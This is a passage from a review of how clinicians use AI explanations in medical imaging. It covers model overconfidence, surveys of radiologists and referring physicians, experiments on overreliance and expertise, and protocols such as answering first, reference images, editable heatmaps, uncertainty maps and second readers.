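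Overconfidence can also be concentrated in one disease. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested several models on X-rays in which radiologists had outlined every pneumothorax. Three of them, HuatuoGPT, Qwen and MedVLM-R1, missed all 432 cases, including the 144 largest, and rejected pneumothorax more firmly than any other finding. A fourth, MedGemma, averaged 99.2% confidence but was right 66.3% of the time. Qwen still contained some information about the disease that its written answers did not show. When the researchers ranked the X-rays by how close it came to answering "yes", those with a pneumothorax tended to rank slightly higher (AUROC 0.586).

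*Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that most of the vision-language models it tested did not reliably decline to answer when the mammogram was removed from the input.

*Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) describes ConRad, a method that uses reinforcement learning to make a report-writing model's stated confidence match the quality of its report. The calibration error, the average gap between the two, fell from 0.310 to 0.034, and the reports stayed about as good as before. Confidence in individual sentences was harder to calibrate than confidence in the whole report. This is a drawback for radiologists, because a report can be right about the heart and wrong about the lung, and they can't tell from an overall score which sentence to check.

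## Which clinicians want explanations, and which gain from them?

Most of the results so far are averages over all participants, which can hide differences between a first-year resident, a radiologist who has read brain scans for twenty years, and the emergency doctor who ordered the scan. These clinicians want different things from an explanation. Beginners usually gain the most from AI advice, but they are also worse at noticing when it is wrong.

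### What clinicians ask for

*Exploring Radiologists' Expectations of Explainable Machine Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis* (Ketabi, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 26 radiologists and 20 residents in Toronto. The questions included what would make a model explainable. The table compares the residents with the senior radiologists, the roughly 14 respondents with more than ten years of experience.

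| What would make a model explainable | Residents | Senior radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Basing its answer on relevant features, such as measurements of the image | 70% | 86% |
| A heatmap | 65% | 79% |
| Standard terminology and scoring systems | 0% | 86% |

Standard terminology here means scales such as BI-RADS. Twelve of 14 seniors wanted it and none of the 20 residents did, which is hard to believe because residents learn the same scales. Perhaps some residents didn't recognise the survey's long name for the option. The seniors' answer fits the way radiologists talk to each other. Of the 46 respondents, 44 said they explain their diagnoses to colleagues by pointing to important imaging features. Concept-based explanations do much the same, but researchers have seldom tested them with clinicians.

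Counterfactual images were the least popular option, chosen by 33% of respondents. This is weak evidence against them, because about half of the respondents had no significant experience with machine learning, so few can have used a counterfactual image.

Of the 46 respondents, 42 said explainability is necessary for trust. Yet most also said that an unexplained model could have a place in their work if it consistently performed as well as radiologists. When judging a model's output, they ranked its performance first, its confidence second and the quality of its explanations third. These answers are compatible if radiologists are willing to use systems they don't fully trust, as people often do. The answers may also show that people readily agree that explainability is necessary when they don't have to give anything up for it.

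The seniors were more worried than the residents about bias in the training data (86% compared with 45%), but only half of the seniors thought an explainable model would be better at revealing it. Their doubt seems justified, since heatmaps kept few clinicians in Jabbour's experiment from being misled by biased models.

Referring physicians, who send patients for imaging, have different needs from radiologists. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *CheXplain*, surveyed 39 referring physicians and 38 radiologists about chest X-rays. They distinguish an explanation, which describes how the system got from the image to its answer, from a justification, which supports the answer with outside evidence. That evidence could be an earlier X-ray of the same patient, a CT scan or the prevalence of the disease. They conclude that radiologists want more explanation, for example marks on the details the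 system examined, while referring physicians care more about justification.

The conclusion about referring physicians is better supported than the one about radiologists, because only the referring physicians answered the survey's questions about AI. The radiologists described how they explain their own readings. One radiologist helped design the prototype that followed, but the six people who tested it were three paediatricians, an internist and two medical students.

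The preference makes sense because a family doctor may be unable to judge whether a white patch is a consolidation, but she can see whether it was there last year. However, justifications can mislead clinicians about how the AI works. The prototype showed the AI's findings alongside the patient's earlier X-rays and X-rays of other patients, and the testers rated these comparisons as its most helpful features. Before using the prototype, five of the six testers could not say why the AI had reached its answer. Afterwards, all six said that it had compared the X-ray with normal and abnormal images and with the patient's earlier ones. But the network takes a single X-ray as input and was not given the earlier ones. Xie and colleagues count the new answers as better understanding, though they also recommend that designers show clearly what input the AI does and doesn't receive.

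### Approval and good use

Clinicians may change their minds about the explanations they want once they see them. Wagner and Schlippe (2026), in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, showed 33 participants chest X-rays with eight kinds of explanation and with none. The paper calls the participants physicians, but 15% were medical students, and only 12% worked in radiology. Most (88%) agreed that it is important for an AI to explain its diagnosis. They rated each of the nine formats from 1 to 5, and the table gives the average ratings for five of them.

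| | Understandable | Complete | Speeds up diagnosis | Usable in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 3.24 | 1.85 | 2.64 | 2.64 |
| Heatmap | 2.73 | 2.03 | 2.06 | 2.42 |
| Box | 3.67 | 2.91 | 3.36 | 3.55 |
| Written report | 3.70 | 3.24 | 3.06 | 3.36 |
| Box and report | 4.18 | 3.91 | 3.82 | 3.88 |

Participants rated the heatmap lower than no explanation on everything except completeness. Most of the radiologists in Toronto had said they wanted heatmaps, but they chose them from a list of options, whereas these participants rated a particular heatmap they were shown. The medical students and doctors in Kayser's experiment also ranked heatmaps last after using them. Radiologists may get more out of a heatmap than other doctors do, so the Toronto survey and this one don't strictly contradict each other.

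Participants saw one right diagnosis and one wrong one in each format. Across all the formats, half of the participants trusted the wrong diagnoses. Even with the box and report, which they liked best, 32% of their own diagnoses were wrong and another 20% were partly wrong. The heatmap led to the most wrong diagnoses, but with two X-rays per format, one hard case could have decided the ranking. The high rating for the box and report shows that participants found it clear and complete, but a description can be clear and complete even if the finding it describes isn't there.

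In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025) saw more agreement with wrong answers. Ten specialists in infectious diseases or emergency medicine at a hospital in Pavia, Italy, reviewed patients with COVID-19. An AI predicted whether each patient needed to be admitted, using a table of symptoms, blood tests and existing illnesses, plus five chest X-ray findings. The clinicians saw three explanations for each patient: a SHAP chart of the most important items, a decision tree that reads as a series of if–then rules, and a Bayesian network, which is a diagram of how the items influence each other.

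The clinicians agreed with 86% of the AI's predictions on average, although the researchers had chosen the cases so that half of the predictions were wrong. Even if the clinicians accepted every correct prediction, they also accepted 72% of the wrong ones. More experienced clinicians tended to agree more often. Two who described themselves as sceptical of AI agreed with 90% of the predictions, while three who were familiar with AI agreed with 70 to 80%.

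These figures probably exaggerate the clinicians' overreliance. A prediction counted as wrong if it differed from what doctors had decided during the pandemic, but some of those patients were borderline, so a specialist who agreed with the AI about them may have had good reasons. The right predictions always came first, so clinicians may have come to trust the AI before they saw the wrong ones. No clinician decided before seeing the AI's prediction or saw a prediction without explanations, so the experiment can't show that the explanations caused the agreement.

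The clinicians liked SHAP best overall, which Bergomi and colleagues attribute to its simple display. Two clinicians who thought aloud as they worked spent about 17 seconds on each SHAP chart but more than 30 on each tree. Familiarity also mattered. Among the emergency doctors, 36% preferred the tree, and one said it resembled the mental flowcharts he used in his work. The researchers suggest that the extra effort of reading the tree could encourage critical thinking, but they couldn't test this because the clinicians judged each patient only after seeing all three explanations.

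It is uncertain whether explanations raise clinicians' trust in AI. Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024) reviewed ten studies in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*. Seven of the studies were on medical images, and four of those seven found that explanations increased trust. One of the four surveyed 295 physicians in Taiwan and found that those who considered AI results more comprehensible were more willing to trust and use them. In another, 70% of pathologists said that explanations had increased their trust. Studies like these record how clinicians believe explanations affect them. The review also covers a randomised comparison of X-rays with and without annotations, which found that the annotations had little or no effect on how much physicians trusted the advice. The reviewers rated the risk of bias as at least moderate in all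 ten studies.

They also point out that more trust is not always better. In one of the studies that didn't involve images, explanations made clinicians prescribing chemotherapy more inclined to accept the AI's recommendations, but no better at identifying the wrong ones. An earlier study by the same team found that some clinicians skipped explanations they considered redundant or too complex.

### Radiologists and other physicians

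Radiologists who are openly sceptical of AI can still follow its advice. In *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021), 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine diagnosed eight chest X-rays with written advice. Human experts had prepared all the advice, which was right for six X-rays and wrong for two. The researchers told some participants that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

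The radiologists rated the advice about half a point lower when they thought it came from an AI, while the other physicians' ratings did not differ significantly. But the label had no significant effect on how accurately either group diagnosed, so the radiologists' lower ratings of AI advice did not help them avoid its mistakes.

Radiologists' expertise gave them some protection against wrong advice. They rated it about one point lower than right advice, while the other physicians rated it 0.4 points lower.

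| | Wrong on both | Right on both | Average error rate (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 27.5% | 28.3% | 50% |
| Internal and emergency physicians | 41.7% | 17.3% | 62% |

Gaube and colleagues call the physicians in the first column "susceptible", but each physician could be misled on only two X-rays, so many would be in that column by chance. If every radiologist had a 50% chance of being misled each time, about 25% would be wrong on both X-rays and 25% right on both, which is close to what happened. The table is therefore good evidence that radiologists as a group resisted wrong advice better than the other physicians, but poor evidence that some radiologists are more easily misled than others. None of the personal characteristics the researchers measured predicted who would be misled.

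Two years later, the team tested visual explanations in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023). The 106 radiologists and 117 internal or emergency medicine physicians received only correct advice. Some X-rays carried an annotation marking where the suggested condition could be seen. The annotation raised accuracy by 5.7 points among the internal and emergency medicine physicians (p = 0.042) and by 3.4 points among the radiologists (p = 0.120). With the annotation, the non-radiologists did about as well as the radiologists.

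The paper's title suggests that only non-specialists benefit, which is a stronger claim than the data support. The effect was statistically significant for non-specialists and not for radiologists, but the two effects differ by only 2.3 points. The p-values imply a standard error of about 3.5 points for that difference, so it could easily be due to chance. On the hardest X-ray, the annotation seemed to help radiologists considerably too. They may need it only when they have trouble finding the abnormality.

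The more serious limitation is that the advice was always right, so the annotation could have raised accuracy just by persuading physicians to follow it. If the AI were right 75% of the time, as in the earlier experiment, a 5.7-point gain on right advice would disappear if the annotation also made physicians 17 points worse at rejecting wrong advice (0.75 × 5.7 ≈ 0.25 × 17). The experiment can't rule out a loss that large, but the other evidence on boxes gives no reason to expect one.

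The non-specialists also rated annotated advice higher, by 0.24 points on a seven-point scale, while the radiologists' ratings hardly changed. Here, the group that liked the annotations more also had the larger measured gain. The annotations did not noticeably increase either group's confidence in its diagnoses.

### Language models and beginners

The gap between beginners and specialists looks much wider in recent experiments with language models. Severin Schramm and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich published one in *Radiology* in May 2026, after a preprint called *The Expertise Paradox*. They gave 12 readers 40 difficult brain MRI cases. For each case, readers described the main finding in writing and listed three possible diagnoses. GPT-4.1 then suggested three diagnoses based on that description, and readers could revise their own list. A list counted as right if it included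 the correct diagnosis.

The figures below come from AuntMinnieEurope, except for the share of misses removed, which is calculated from them. The last column shows the range for GPT-4.1 and two other models given the same descriptions.

| Readers (four per group) | Unaided | With GPT-4.1 | Share of misses removed | Models alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurology and neurosurgery residents | 43.2% | 62.6% | 34% | 63.2–67.1% |
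| Radiology residents | 59.6% | 74.4% | 37% | 71.8–77.6% |
| Neuroradiologists | 83.1% | 87.5% | 26% | 78.8–83.8% |

The neurology and neurosurgery residents gained 19.4 points. The neuroradiologists gained 4.4 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.086), but much of this difference arose because they had less room to improve. The groups were much closer in the share of missed diagnoses that GPT-4.1 helped them find.

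The last column shows more about how the readers used the advice. The neurology and neurosurgery residents finished slightly below the models' own accuracy, so they would have done about as well by copying the model's list. The neuroradiologists finished above all three models and above their own unaided score, so they must have kept some right diagnoses that GPT-4.1 had left out and adopted some that they had missed on their own. Designers hope for this complementarity, but only the neuroradiologists clearly achieved it. Their whole gain was seven readings out of 160, from four readers and 40 cases.

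GPT-4.1 never saw the scans, so the quality of its advice depended on the reader's description. Independent experts found that more experienced readers wrote more accurate and complete descriptions. If a resident overlooks a finding, the model can't take it into account. In one case of a rare tumour, subependymal giant cell astrocytoma, GPT-4.1 suggested the right diagnosis from the neuroradiologist's description, but the resident still didn't get the diagnosis right.

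A study published in the *American Journal of Roentgenology* in May 2026 used a similar design with Gemini 3.0 Pro and 93 complex chest cases. OC Academy's *Can AI Outperform Human Radiologists in Diagnostic Reasoning?* (2026) reports that the readers were five experienced thoracic radiologists and five residents. Gemini was right in 52.7% of cases when using the images directly, 60.4% with the residents' descriptions and 67.3% with the radiologists' descriptions. Omnicuris reports that the experienced radiologists did not become significantly more accurate with Gemini's help. The journal's podcast page, AJR (2026), summarises the study as a warning that language models can either improve or hinder a reader's performance.

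Specialists can gain more from AI support when they lack information they would normally have. In *Impact of Large Language Model Assistance on Radiologists’ Diagnostic Performance* (2026), a study from Chonnam National University in South Korea, readers saw each of 127 brain tumours as a few selected MRI images on a single slide. ReachMD's *Examining LLM Assistance in Brain Tumor MRI Interpretation* (2026) reports that with suggestions from large language models, top-three accuracy rose from 62.5% to 81.1% for three trainees and from 80.7% to 90.2% for two board-certified neuroradiologists. Both groups missed about half as many diagnoses with the suggestions. Neuroradiologists who could scroll through the whole scan would probably have missed fewer before seeing the suggestions.

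These three experiments compare readers before and after they saw AI suggestions. They show who gains from the advice, but none had a group that saw the same suggestions without an explanation. The trial by Spitzer and colleagues did vary the explanation, but all its participants were practising radiologists, so it can't show whether a chain of thought would help beginners more.

### More to gain, harder to check

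When the AI is wrong, a clinician benefits from its explanation only by noticing that something in it doesn't fit the scan. That takes the same knowledge as reading the scan without help. If the explanation says that a tumour "crosses the midline", a neuroradiologist can see at once whether it does, but a neurology resident may be unable to tell from the same images and so may accept the claim.

The Korean study of written rationales in chest imaging supports this. As RT Medical reports, expertise made readers less likely to accept the model's wrong suggestions (odds ratio 0.54). If this effect and the odds ratio of 1.71 for better rationales simply multiply, they roughly cancel out (1.71 × 0.54 = 0.92), and an expert given a better rationale would accept about as many wrong suggestions as a less expert reader given a worse one. Readers who had been more confident in their own diagnosis also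 accepted fewer wrong suggestions (odds ratio 0.80). The study had only ten readers, so a few of them could have strongly influenced these estimates.

Other experiments also suggest that expertise helps people resist wrong AI advice. In the mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues, very experienced radiologists overcame wrong suggestions more than twice as often as inexperienced ones. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports an MIT study in which non-experts tended to defer even to a language model's wrong diagnoses, while clinicians were more likely to recognise the mistakes. The Pavia experiment is the exception, since agreement rose with experience. But years in practice are a crude measure of expertise. An infectious disease specialist with a long career may have had no more practice than a junior colleague at judging a COVID-19 prediction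 from a table.

A hypothetical example shows how beginners' larger gain from explanations combines with their weaker ability to catch wrong advice. Suppose an explanation raises the share of right advice that beginners follow by 6 percentage points but lowers the share of wrong advice they override by 12. For specialists, both changes are 3 points. The gains are roughly those that Gaube and colleagues measured for annotations, and the losses are made up. The table shows the change in overall accuracy.

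| AI accuracy | Beginners | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | +4.2 points | +2.4 points |
| 0.80 | +2.4 points | +1.8 points |
| 0.60 | −1.2 points | +0.6 points |

Beginners gain more from explanations than specialists do when the AI is very accurate. But beginners benefit only if the AI is right at least 67% of the time, while specialists break even at 50%. Explanations would therefore help beginners most in a trial with an excellent AI, but could harm beginners alone in a trial with a mediocre one.

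Beginners are at a further disadvantage when the model works from the reader's own description, because their descriptions lead to worse advice. In Schramm's experiment, the models were right about 65% of the time with the neurology and neurosurgery residents' descriptions and about 80% with the neuroradiologists'. At those rates, beginners would lose 0.3 points from the addition of the invented explanation, and specialists would gain 1.8. The suggestions themselves helped the residents a great deal, so this calculation is no reason to withhold AI advice from them.

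Beginners might do better with explanations based on evidence that takes less skill to check, such as an earlier scan of the same patient or a typical case of each likely diagnosis. The referring physicians who helped design CheXplain asked for similar evidence. Nobody seems to have tested whether it helps beginners reject wrong advice more than it helps specialists.

### Learning from the AI

An explanation could also be worth showing to beginners if it taught them to read scans better, even if it did little for the current patient. But using an AI tool doesn't guarantee that beginners learn more. In *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence and Traditional Learning Tools for Chest X‐Ray Interpretation*, researchers randomly assigned ten medical students to use either an AI tool called Chester or the reference website Radiopaedia while answering 25 multiple-choice questions. The median score was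 13 with Chester and 15 with Radiopaedia. The difference was not significant, and was unlikely to be with only five students in each group.

The better evidence comes from an experiment at the Technical University of Darmstadt, reported in *Promoting Learning Through Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Ellenrieder, Kallina and colleagues, 2023). Radiologists outlined brain tumours by hand, on 690 scans in total, with support from an AI system. Different radiologists used different versions of the system, which performed either well or poorly and either explained its output or didn't. This design separates the effect of the explanation from that of the advice, which most studies of beginners don't do.

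Radiologists learned more when the AI system's output came with explanations, and the benefit was clearest when the system performed poorly. Medical Xpress (2023) reports that poor output without an explanation could make radiologists worse at the task, as though they had picked up the system's mistakes. Explanations prevented this, and some radiologists learned from the poor system's errors. A person who sees why a system went wrong can treat its output as an example of what to avoid instead of copying it.

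If the result holds for diagnosis, explanations would have a benefit that accuracy on the current case doesn't measure. It would also complicate the case against giving them to beginners, who have the most to learn. But a radiologist outlining a tumour can immediately check the AI's line against the edge she sees on the scan. A resident who accepts a well-explained wrong diagnosis may not find out until a biopsy comes back weeks later, and if nobody tells him the result, he may learn the wrong lesson from the explanation.

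## How can a reading be arranged so that clinicians check the AI?

Most experiments so far varied what clinicians saw next to the AI's answer. A hospital can also vary the procedure: when the answer appears, what the clinician must do before or after seeing it, and which cases she reads. Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023), in *Rams, Hounds and White Boxes*, call such a procedure a collaboration protocol. A good protocol should get the clinician to compare the AI's answer with the scan before accepting it, without taking more time than a radiology department can spare.

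### Who answers first?

One safeguard is to have the clinician commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. She then has to search the whole image herself, without being influenced by a wrong suggestion. The FDA required this order for early mammography software. But people tend to stick with an answer they have already given, so she may ignore good advice. A review of chest imaging, *Machine Learning and Deep Learning in Cardiothoracic Imaging* (2022), called the choice of order controversial.

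Cabitza and colleagues compared the two orders with 12 Italian radiologists, who looked for abnormalities in 240 knee MRI examinations. A simulated AI gave advice that was right 80% of the time. For half of the cases, the radiologists saw the AI's diagnosis from the start. For the other half, they recorded their own diagnosis first, then saw the AI's and could change theirs. In each half, 60 cases came with a Grad-CAM heatmap and 60 without, so the experiment can separate the effect of the order from that of the explanation.

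The paper reports accuracy separately for eight knee specialists and four less specialised radiologists, but the table shows the average over all 12. Their first answers, before any advice, were right 79.7% of the time.

| | Advice alone | Advice with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist answers first | 84.7% | 77.7% |
| AI answers first | 83.7% | 85.0% |

Radiologists were significantly more accurate overall when the AI answered first (p = 0.033), but this advantage came entirely from the cases with heatmaps. With advice alone, radiologists were one point more accurate when they answered first, a negligible difference. None of the differences between individual conditions was statistically significant.

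The 77.7% is odd because it is lower than the radiologists' accuracy before they saw any advice. Cabitza and colleagues suggest that explanations make all advice more convincing, whether right or wrong, and they measured significantly more automation bias when a heatmap followed the radiologist's first answer. That effect alone can't explain the figure, because the AI was about as accurate as the radiologists, and giving in to it more often regardless of whether it was right would have left them at about 80%. They must also have given in more readily when it was wrong.

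The 60 cases in that condition may also have been harder, or the AI may have given worse advice on them. Cabitza and colleagues could have checked this by reporting the radiologists' first answers separately for cases with and without heatmaps, but they give only a combined figure.

Their second experiment tested the order more directly, though it used electrocardiograms (ECGs), which are tracings of the heart's electrical activity, not scans. They randomly assigned 44 cardiology residents and specialists to one order or the other. Each read 20 ECGs with advice that was right 70% of the time.

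| | Residents | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 45% | 66% |
| Clinician first, then advice | 63% | 68% |
| AI first | 83% | 82% |

Written explanations changed these figures by at most 4 points. Specialists who had already committed to a diagnosis gained only 2 points from the advice and finished below the AI's own 70%, as expected if they were defending their first answers. Those who saw the AI's diagnosis first reached 82%. To do so, they must have overridden about 40% of its wrong advice, even if they followed all of its correct advice. This group never read without the AI, so its members may have been somewhat better readers to begin with, but a gap this large between the groups is unlikely to be chance.

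Cabitza and colleagues had expected the opposite result, since experiments with laypeople had favoured answering first. They suggest, but did not test, that an early AI answer replaces the doctor's quick impression and frees her to reason about the case. Committing to an answer first also does not always stop clinicians from using the AI's advice. The neurosurgeons in Jin's study graded each tumour before seeing the AI's answer, and still ended up as accurate as the AI.

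Having the clinician answer first also takes more work. *Five Degrees of Separation*, a later paper by Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2025), counts the human decisions each procedure requires. A hundred scans need 100 decisions if the AI answers first and 200 if the clinician does. These counts exaggerate the difference in time, because confirming a diagnosis takes much less time than making one. The paper gives no reading times.

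Having clinicians answer before they see the AI's answer adds a decision, but it gives the hospital a record of how well they read without help. The hospital can use this record to see whether the AI improves clinicians' answers and whether their own skills are declining. For this reason, Cabitza and colleagues recommend having clinicians answer first when a hospital introduces an AI system, and again at regular intervals. A department could do this for a small sample of its scans and show the AI's answer early for the rest.

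### Reference images for comparison

Another approach is to give the clinician something to check the AI's answer against. In *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024) argue that explanations help mainly when they let people verify the answer. Their method, 2-Factor Retrieval, shows the AI's diagnosis with four X-rays that other physicians have given the same diagnosis.

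Suppose the AI labels an X-ray "pneumothorax". The physician sees the patient's image and four confirmed cases of pneumothorax. The confirmed cases show a thin line where the edge of the collapsed lung has pulled away from the chest wall, and a dark area without blood vessels beyond it. She looks for the same line in the patient's X-ray. If it isn't there, she has a reason to reject the AI's answer. The two "factors" are the software retrieving suitable images and the physician judging that they match the patient's X-ray.

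The software chooses four images labeled with the suggested diagnosis, like the examples in a textbook, so they don't show how the AI reached its answer. Choosing images by label makes the method easy to add to any AI system, and the physician can't mistake a feature of the model for a feature of the patient.

Solomon and colleagues tested it with 69 physicians in the United States and Canada, 25 of them radiologists. Each physician diagnosed 12 chest X-rays by choosing the most important finding from 14 options, and rated their confidence from 1 to 10. Three of the X-rays came without AI, three with the AI's diagnosis alone, three with a heatmap that the physician could open, and three with reference images. The AI was right on two-thirds of the X-rays. The last column is a weighted average of the other two.

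| | AI right | AI wrong | All X-rays (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 45% | 24% | 38% |
| AI advice alone | 64% | 27% | 52% |
| Advice with heatmap | 65% | 25% | 52% |
| Advice with reference images | 69% | 27% | 55% |

The paper gives physicians' "overall" accuracy with reference images as 70%, but this is the rounded figure for X-rays on which the AI's advice was right. Across all the X-rays, physicians were about 3 points more accurate with reference images than with AI advice alone. This gain could easily be due to chance, since the individual figures have standard errors of 6 to 7 points, and the paper reports no significance test for the comparison.

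The reference images were supposed to help physicians notice the AI's wrong answers, but they made no difference. When the AI was wrong, physicians were right 27% of the time, whether they saw the images or only the AI's advice. They did about as badly without any AI, so Solomon and colleagues conclude that physicians fall back on their own expertise when the AI is wrong. But the AI's mistakes were on harder X-rays, where physicians' accuracy was already low and wrong advice could not reduce it much. An experiment with easier X-rays and deliberately wrong labels would test the method better.

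With correct advice and reference images, physicians with up to ten years of experience were right about 70% of the time, and those with more experience about 65%. Radiologists were right about 65% of the time with reference images, 60% with advice alone and 50% with a heatmap. Each of those percentages comes from roughly 50 answers, so the 5-point gain from reference images amounts to two or three answers. Other physicians did about equally well with reference images and heatmaps. With a heatmap, they were about 20 points more accurate than the radiologists. This is strange, since the images were chest X-rays, which radiologists should read better. Some radiologists may have chosen another finding that was present but did not count as the correct answer.

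Solomon and colleagues also emphasise cases where physicians had little confidence. Accuracy on these was about 30% with reference images, 15% with advice alone and 10% with a heatmap. But physicians rated their confidence after seeing the advice, so each figure may cover a different mix of X-rays. Reference images could have produced the higher figure by making physicians unsure about X-rays they were diagnosing correctly.

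The physician has four more images to look at, though the paper doesn't report how long this took. In the trial by Prinster and colleagues, physicians took about 4 seconds longer per X-ray with a typical case for comparison than with a box, and the typical case wasn't reliably better at exposing wrong advice. In both designs, physicians saw examples only of the diagnosis the AI had suggested. A skin fold can look a lot like a pneumothorax on an X-ray, so a physician who sees four examples of pneumothorax may not notice the difference without also seeing examples of skin folds.

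### Arguments for both answers

Judicial explanations present the case for each possible answer, as opposing lawyers would in court, and let the clinician decide. For a suspected spinal fracture, the screen might show two sets of similar X-rays, one with fractures and one without. Because the AI doesn't recommend an answer, the clinician has to compare the evidence herself.

*Never Tell Me the Odds* (2024), by Cabitza, Natali and colleagues, tested this version with 16 orthopaedists. They first looked for vertebral fractures on X-rays without help, then saw similar cases for each answer (fracture or no fracture) and gave a final diagnosis. Their accuracy did not improve noticeably, but they became more confident. The less experienced doctors in particular found the comparison useful. Greater confidence without greater accuracy may not be a benefit, because a doctor who feels sure is less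 likely to ask a colleague.

Withholding the AI's answer also loses most of the benefit of an accurate AI. A radiologist who is right 75% of the time would do better to copy an AI that is right 90% of the time than to weigh two sets of examples, unless the examples raised her own accuracy to 90%. Giving both answers equal space may also make an unlikely diagnosis look plausible. A compromise would be to show the AI's answer and its probability with the strongest argument for the main alternative. *Fostering Human-AI interaction* (Bergomi, 2024), a plan for doctoral research, lists remedies to test, including presenting arguments for outcomes the AI did not predict and delaying the AI's prediction.

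Cabitza and colleagues group judicial explanations with other designs that add deliberate friction, small obstacles that make it harder to accept advice without thinking. The simplest design has the clinician answer first. A system can also show its advice only on request, make the user wait, or decline to answer when unsure.

*To Trust or to Think* (2021), by Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos, tested several such obstacles on laypeople making decisions about food. People followed wrong advice less often with the obstacles than with explanations alone, but they gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. In a hospital, that dislike could matter as much as the lost time, because radiologists who find a step annoying will probably learn to click through it. The obstacles also slow people down when the advice is right, so with an accurate AI most of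 the extra effort goes into checking answers that needed no correction.

### Heatmaps that radiologists can edit

With most systems, a radiologist who sees that the heatmap marks the wrong place can only overrule the model's answer. An editable heatmap would let her redraw the region and have the model recalculate its answer. Mingkai Li, Zhi Zhang and colleagues have developed an interactive model of this kind for hepatocellular carcinoma, the most common primary liver cancer (*Interactive Explainable Deep Learning Model for Hepatocellular Carcinoma Diagnosis at Gadoxetic Acid–enhanced MRI*, 2025).

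Morton (2025) reports in *Explainable DL MRI model shows promise diagnosing liver cancer* that the study's model detected 91.6% of the cancers in a test set of 194 images and correctly ruled out cancer in 90.7% of the other lesions. Two radiologists then read scans with and without the model's help. With it, one radiologist's sensitivity rose from 72% to 86% and the other's from 74% to 89%, while their specificities stayed at 93% and 95%.

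The radiologists' large gains don't show that editing helps. In the assisted readings that Morton describes, the radiologists saw boxes on the images, the model's diagnosis and its estimated probability. The report doesn't mention that they redrew anything, or that anyone tested the same advice without boxes. The advice alone could explain the gains, since the model was much more sensitive than either radiologist working unaided. To test whether editing helps, researchers would have to compare radiologists who can correct the region with others who see the same heatmap but can't change it.

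Editing also takes work. The researchers supplied the model with five hand-drawn boxes for each lesion, one for each type of MRI image. If a hospital had to do the same, a radiologist would need to find and mark each lesion before the model could diagnose it.

A recalculated answer can seem to confirm a radiologist's suspicion more strongly than it does. If she suspects cancer in one spot and moves the marked region there, the model may change its answer to "cancer". That answer is weaker evidence than an independent one because she chose what the model should examine. The interface could reduce this problem by showing both the original and recalculated answers and recording the change.

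In *Explainable HCC Diagnosis on Dynamic Contrast-Enhanced MRI with a Li-RADS Concept Bottleneck*, Monnin, Jeltsch and colleagues (2026) build standard liver findings into a network for diagnosing the same disease. With this design, a radiologist could correct a finding instead of a region.

### Saying when the AI is unsure

A system could save clinicians effort by flagging which answers to check. The usual way is to show a confidence or uncertainty score. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026) add an explanation of where the uncertainty comes from.

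Their method starts with a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and uses those numbers to make its prediction. A second network tries to rebuild the original image from the same numbers. If the image resembles the training data, the copy should be good, and if the image is unusual, the copy will be poor and the prediction is less likely to be right. The software measures the error at each pixel and weights it by how much that pixel matters to the prediction:

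uncertainty = Σⱼ wⱼ × |xⱼ − x̂ⱼ|

Here xⱼ is the value of pixel j in the original, x̂ⱼ is its value in the copy, and the weights wⱼ add up to 1. In an invented example with two regions, the cell nucleus has an error of 0.6 and a weight of 0.8, and the background has an error of 0.9 and a weight of 0.2. The nucleus contributes 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 and the background 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, for a total of 0.66. The user sees the total as a score and the two contributions as a coloured map, on which the nucleus would be brighter even though the software rebuilt the background less well.

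In the researchers' own tests, the score distinguished correct from incorrect predictions well on microscope images of blood cells (AUROC 0.93) but less well on retinal scans (0.786).

Five medical experts then judged nine predictions about blood cells. Three were right with low uncertainty, three wrong with high uncertainty, and three wrong with low uncertainty. The experts first saw the image, the prediction and the uncertainty score, and said how much they agreed with the prediction. They then saw the uncertainty map and said whether it had changed their confidence.

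The experts agreed with wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses, and Wang and colleagues conclude that uncertainty scores alone are not enough to prevent overreliance. But half of those 30 responses concerned predictions that the system had wrongly presented as fairly certain, so an expert who trusted the score would have been misled. The paper doesn't report how many of the 12 agreements came from these cases, so it is unclear whether the experts mostly used the score as intended and were misled by it, or mostly ignored warnings of high uncertainty.

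The experts gave their agreement before they saw the map, so the 12 responses don't show that the map failed. After they saw it, their confidence tended to rise for right predictions and fall for wrong ones with high uncertainty. The effect was mixed for wrong predictions with low uncertainty. In four responses, confidence in a wrong prediction rose. The experts said this was because the map matched their own doubts about the image, which apparently reassured them.

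None of the experts gave a final diagnosis after seeing the map, so the study measured confidence but not accuracy. Computing the uncertainty takes about 2 milliseconds per image, but the clinician has to interpret another number and another coloured map, and the study doesn't report how long that took.

### Sending disagreements to a second clinician

In all the designs above, one clinician judges the AI's advice. In *Five Degrees of Separation*, Cabitza and colleagues propose a design in which no clinician sees that advice. One clinician and the AI read each scan separately, and if they agree, their answer stands. Otherwise, a second clinician reads the scan without knowing either answer, and the majority decides. A similar arrangement avoided many second readings in simulated breast screening.

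The mathematics shows when this should work better than asking the first clinician to reconsider. Let h be a clinician's accuracy on her own, p the AI's accuracy, and d the share of cases on which they disagree. Let r be how often the first clinician ends up with the right answer when she reconsiders a disagreement. For yes-or-no questions, and if everyone's errors are independent,

accuracy if the first clinician reconsiders = h × p + d × r

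accuracy if a second clinician decides = h × p + d × h

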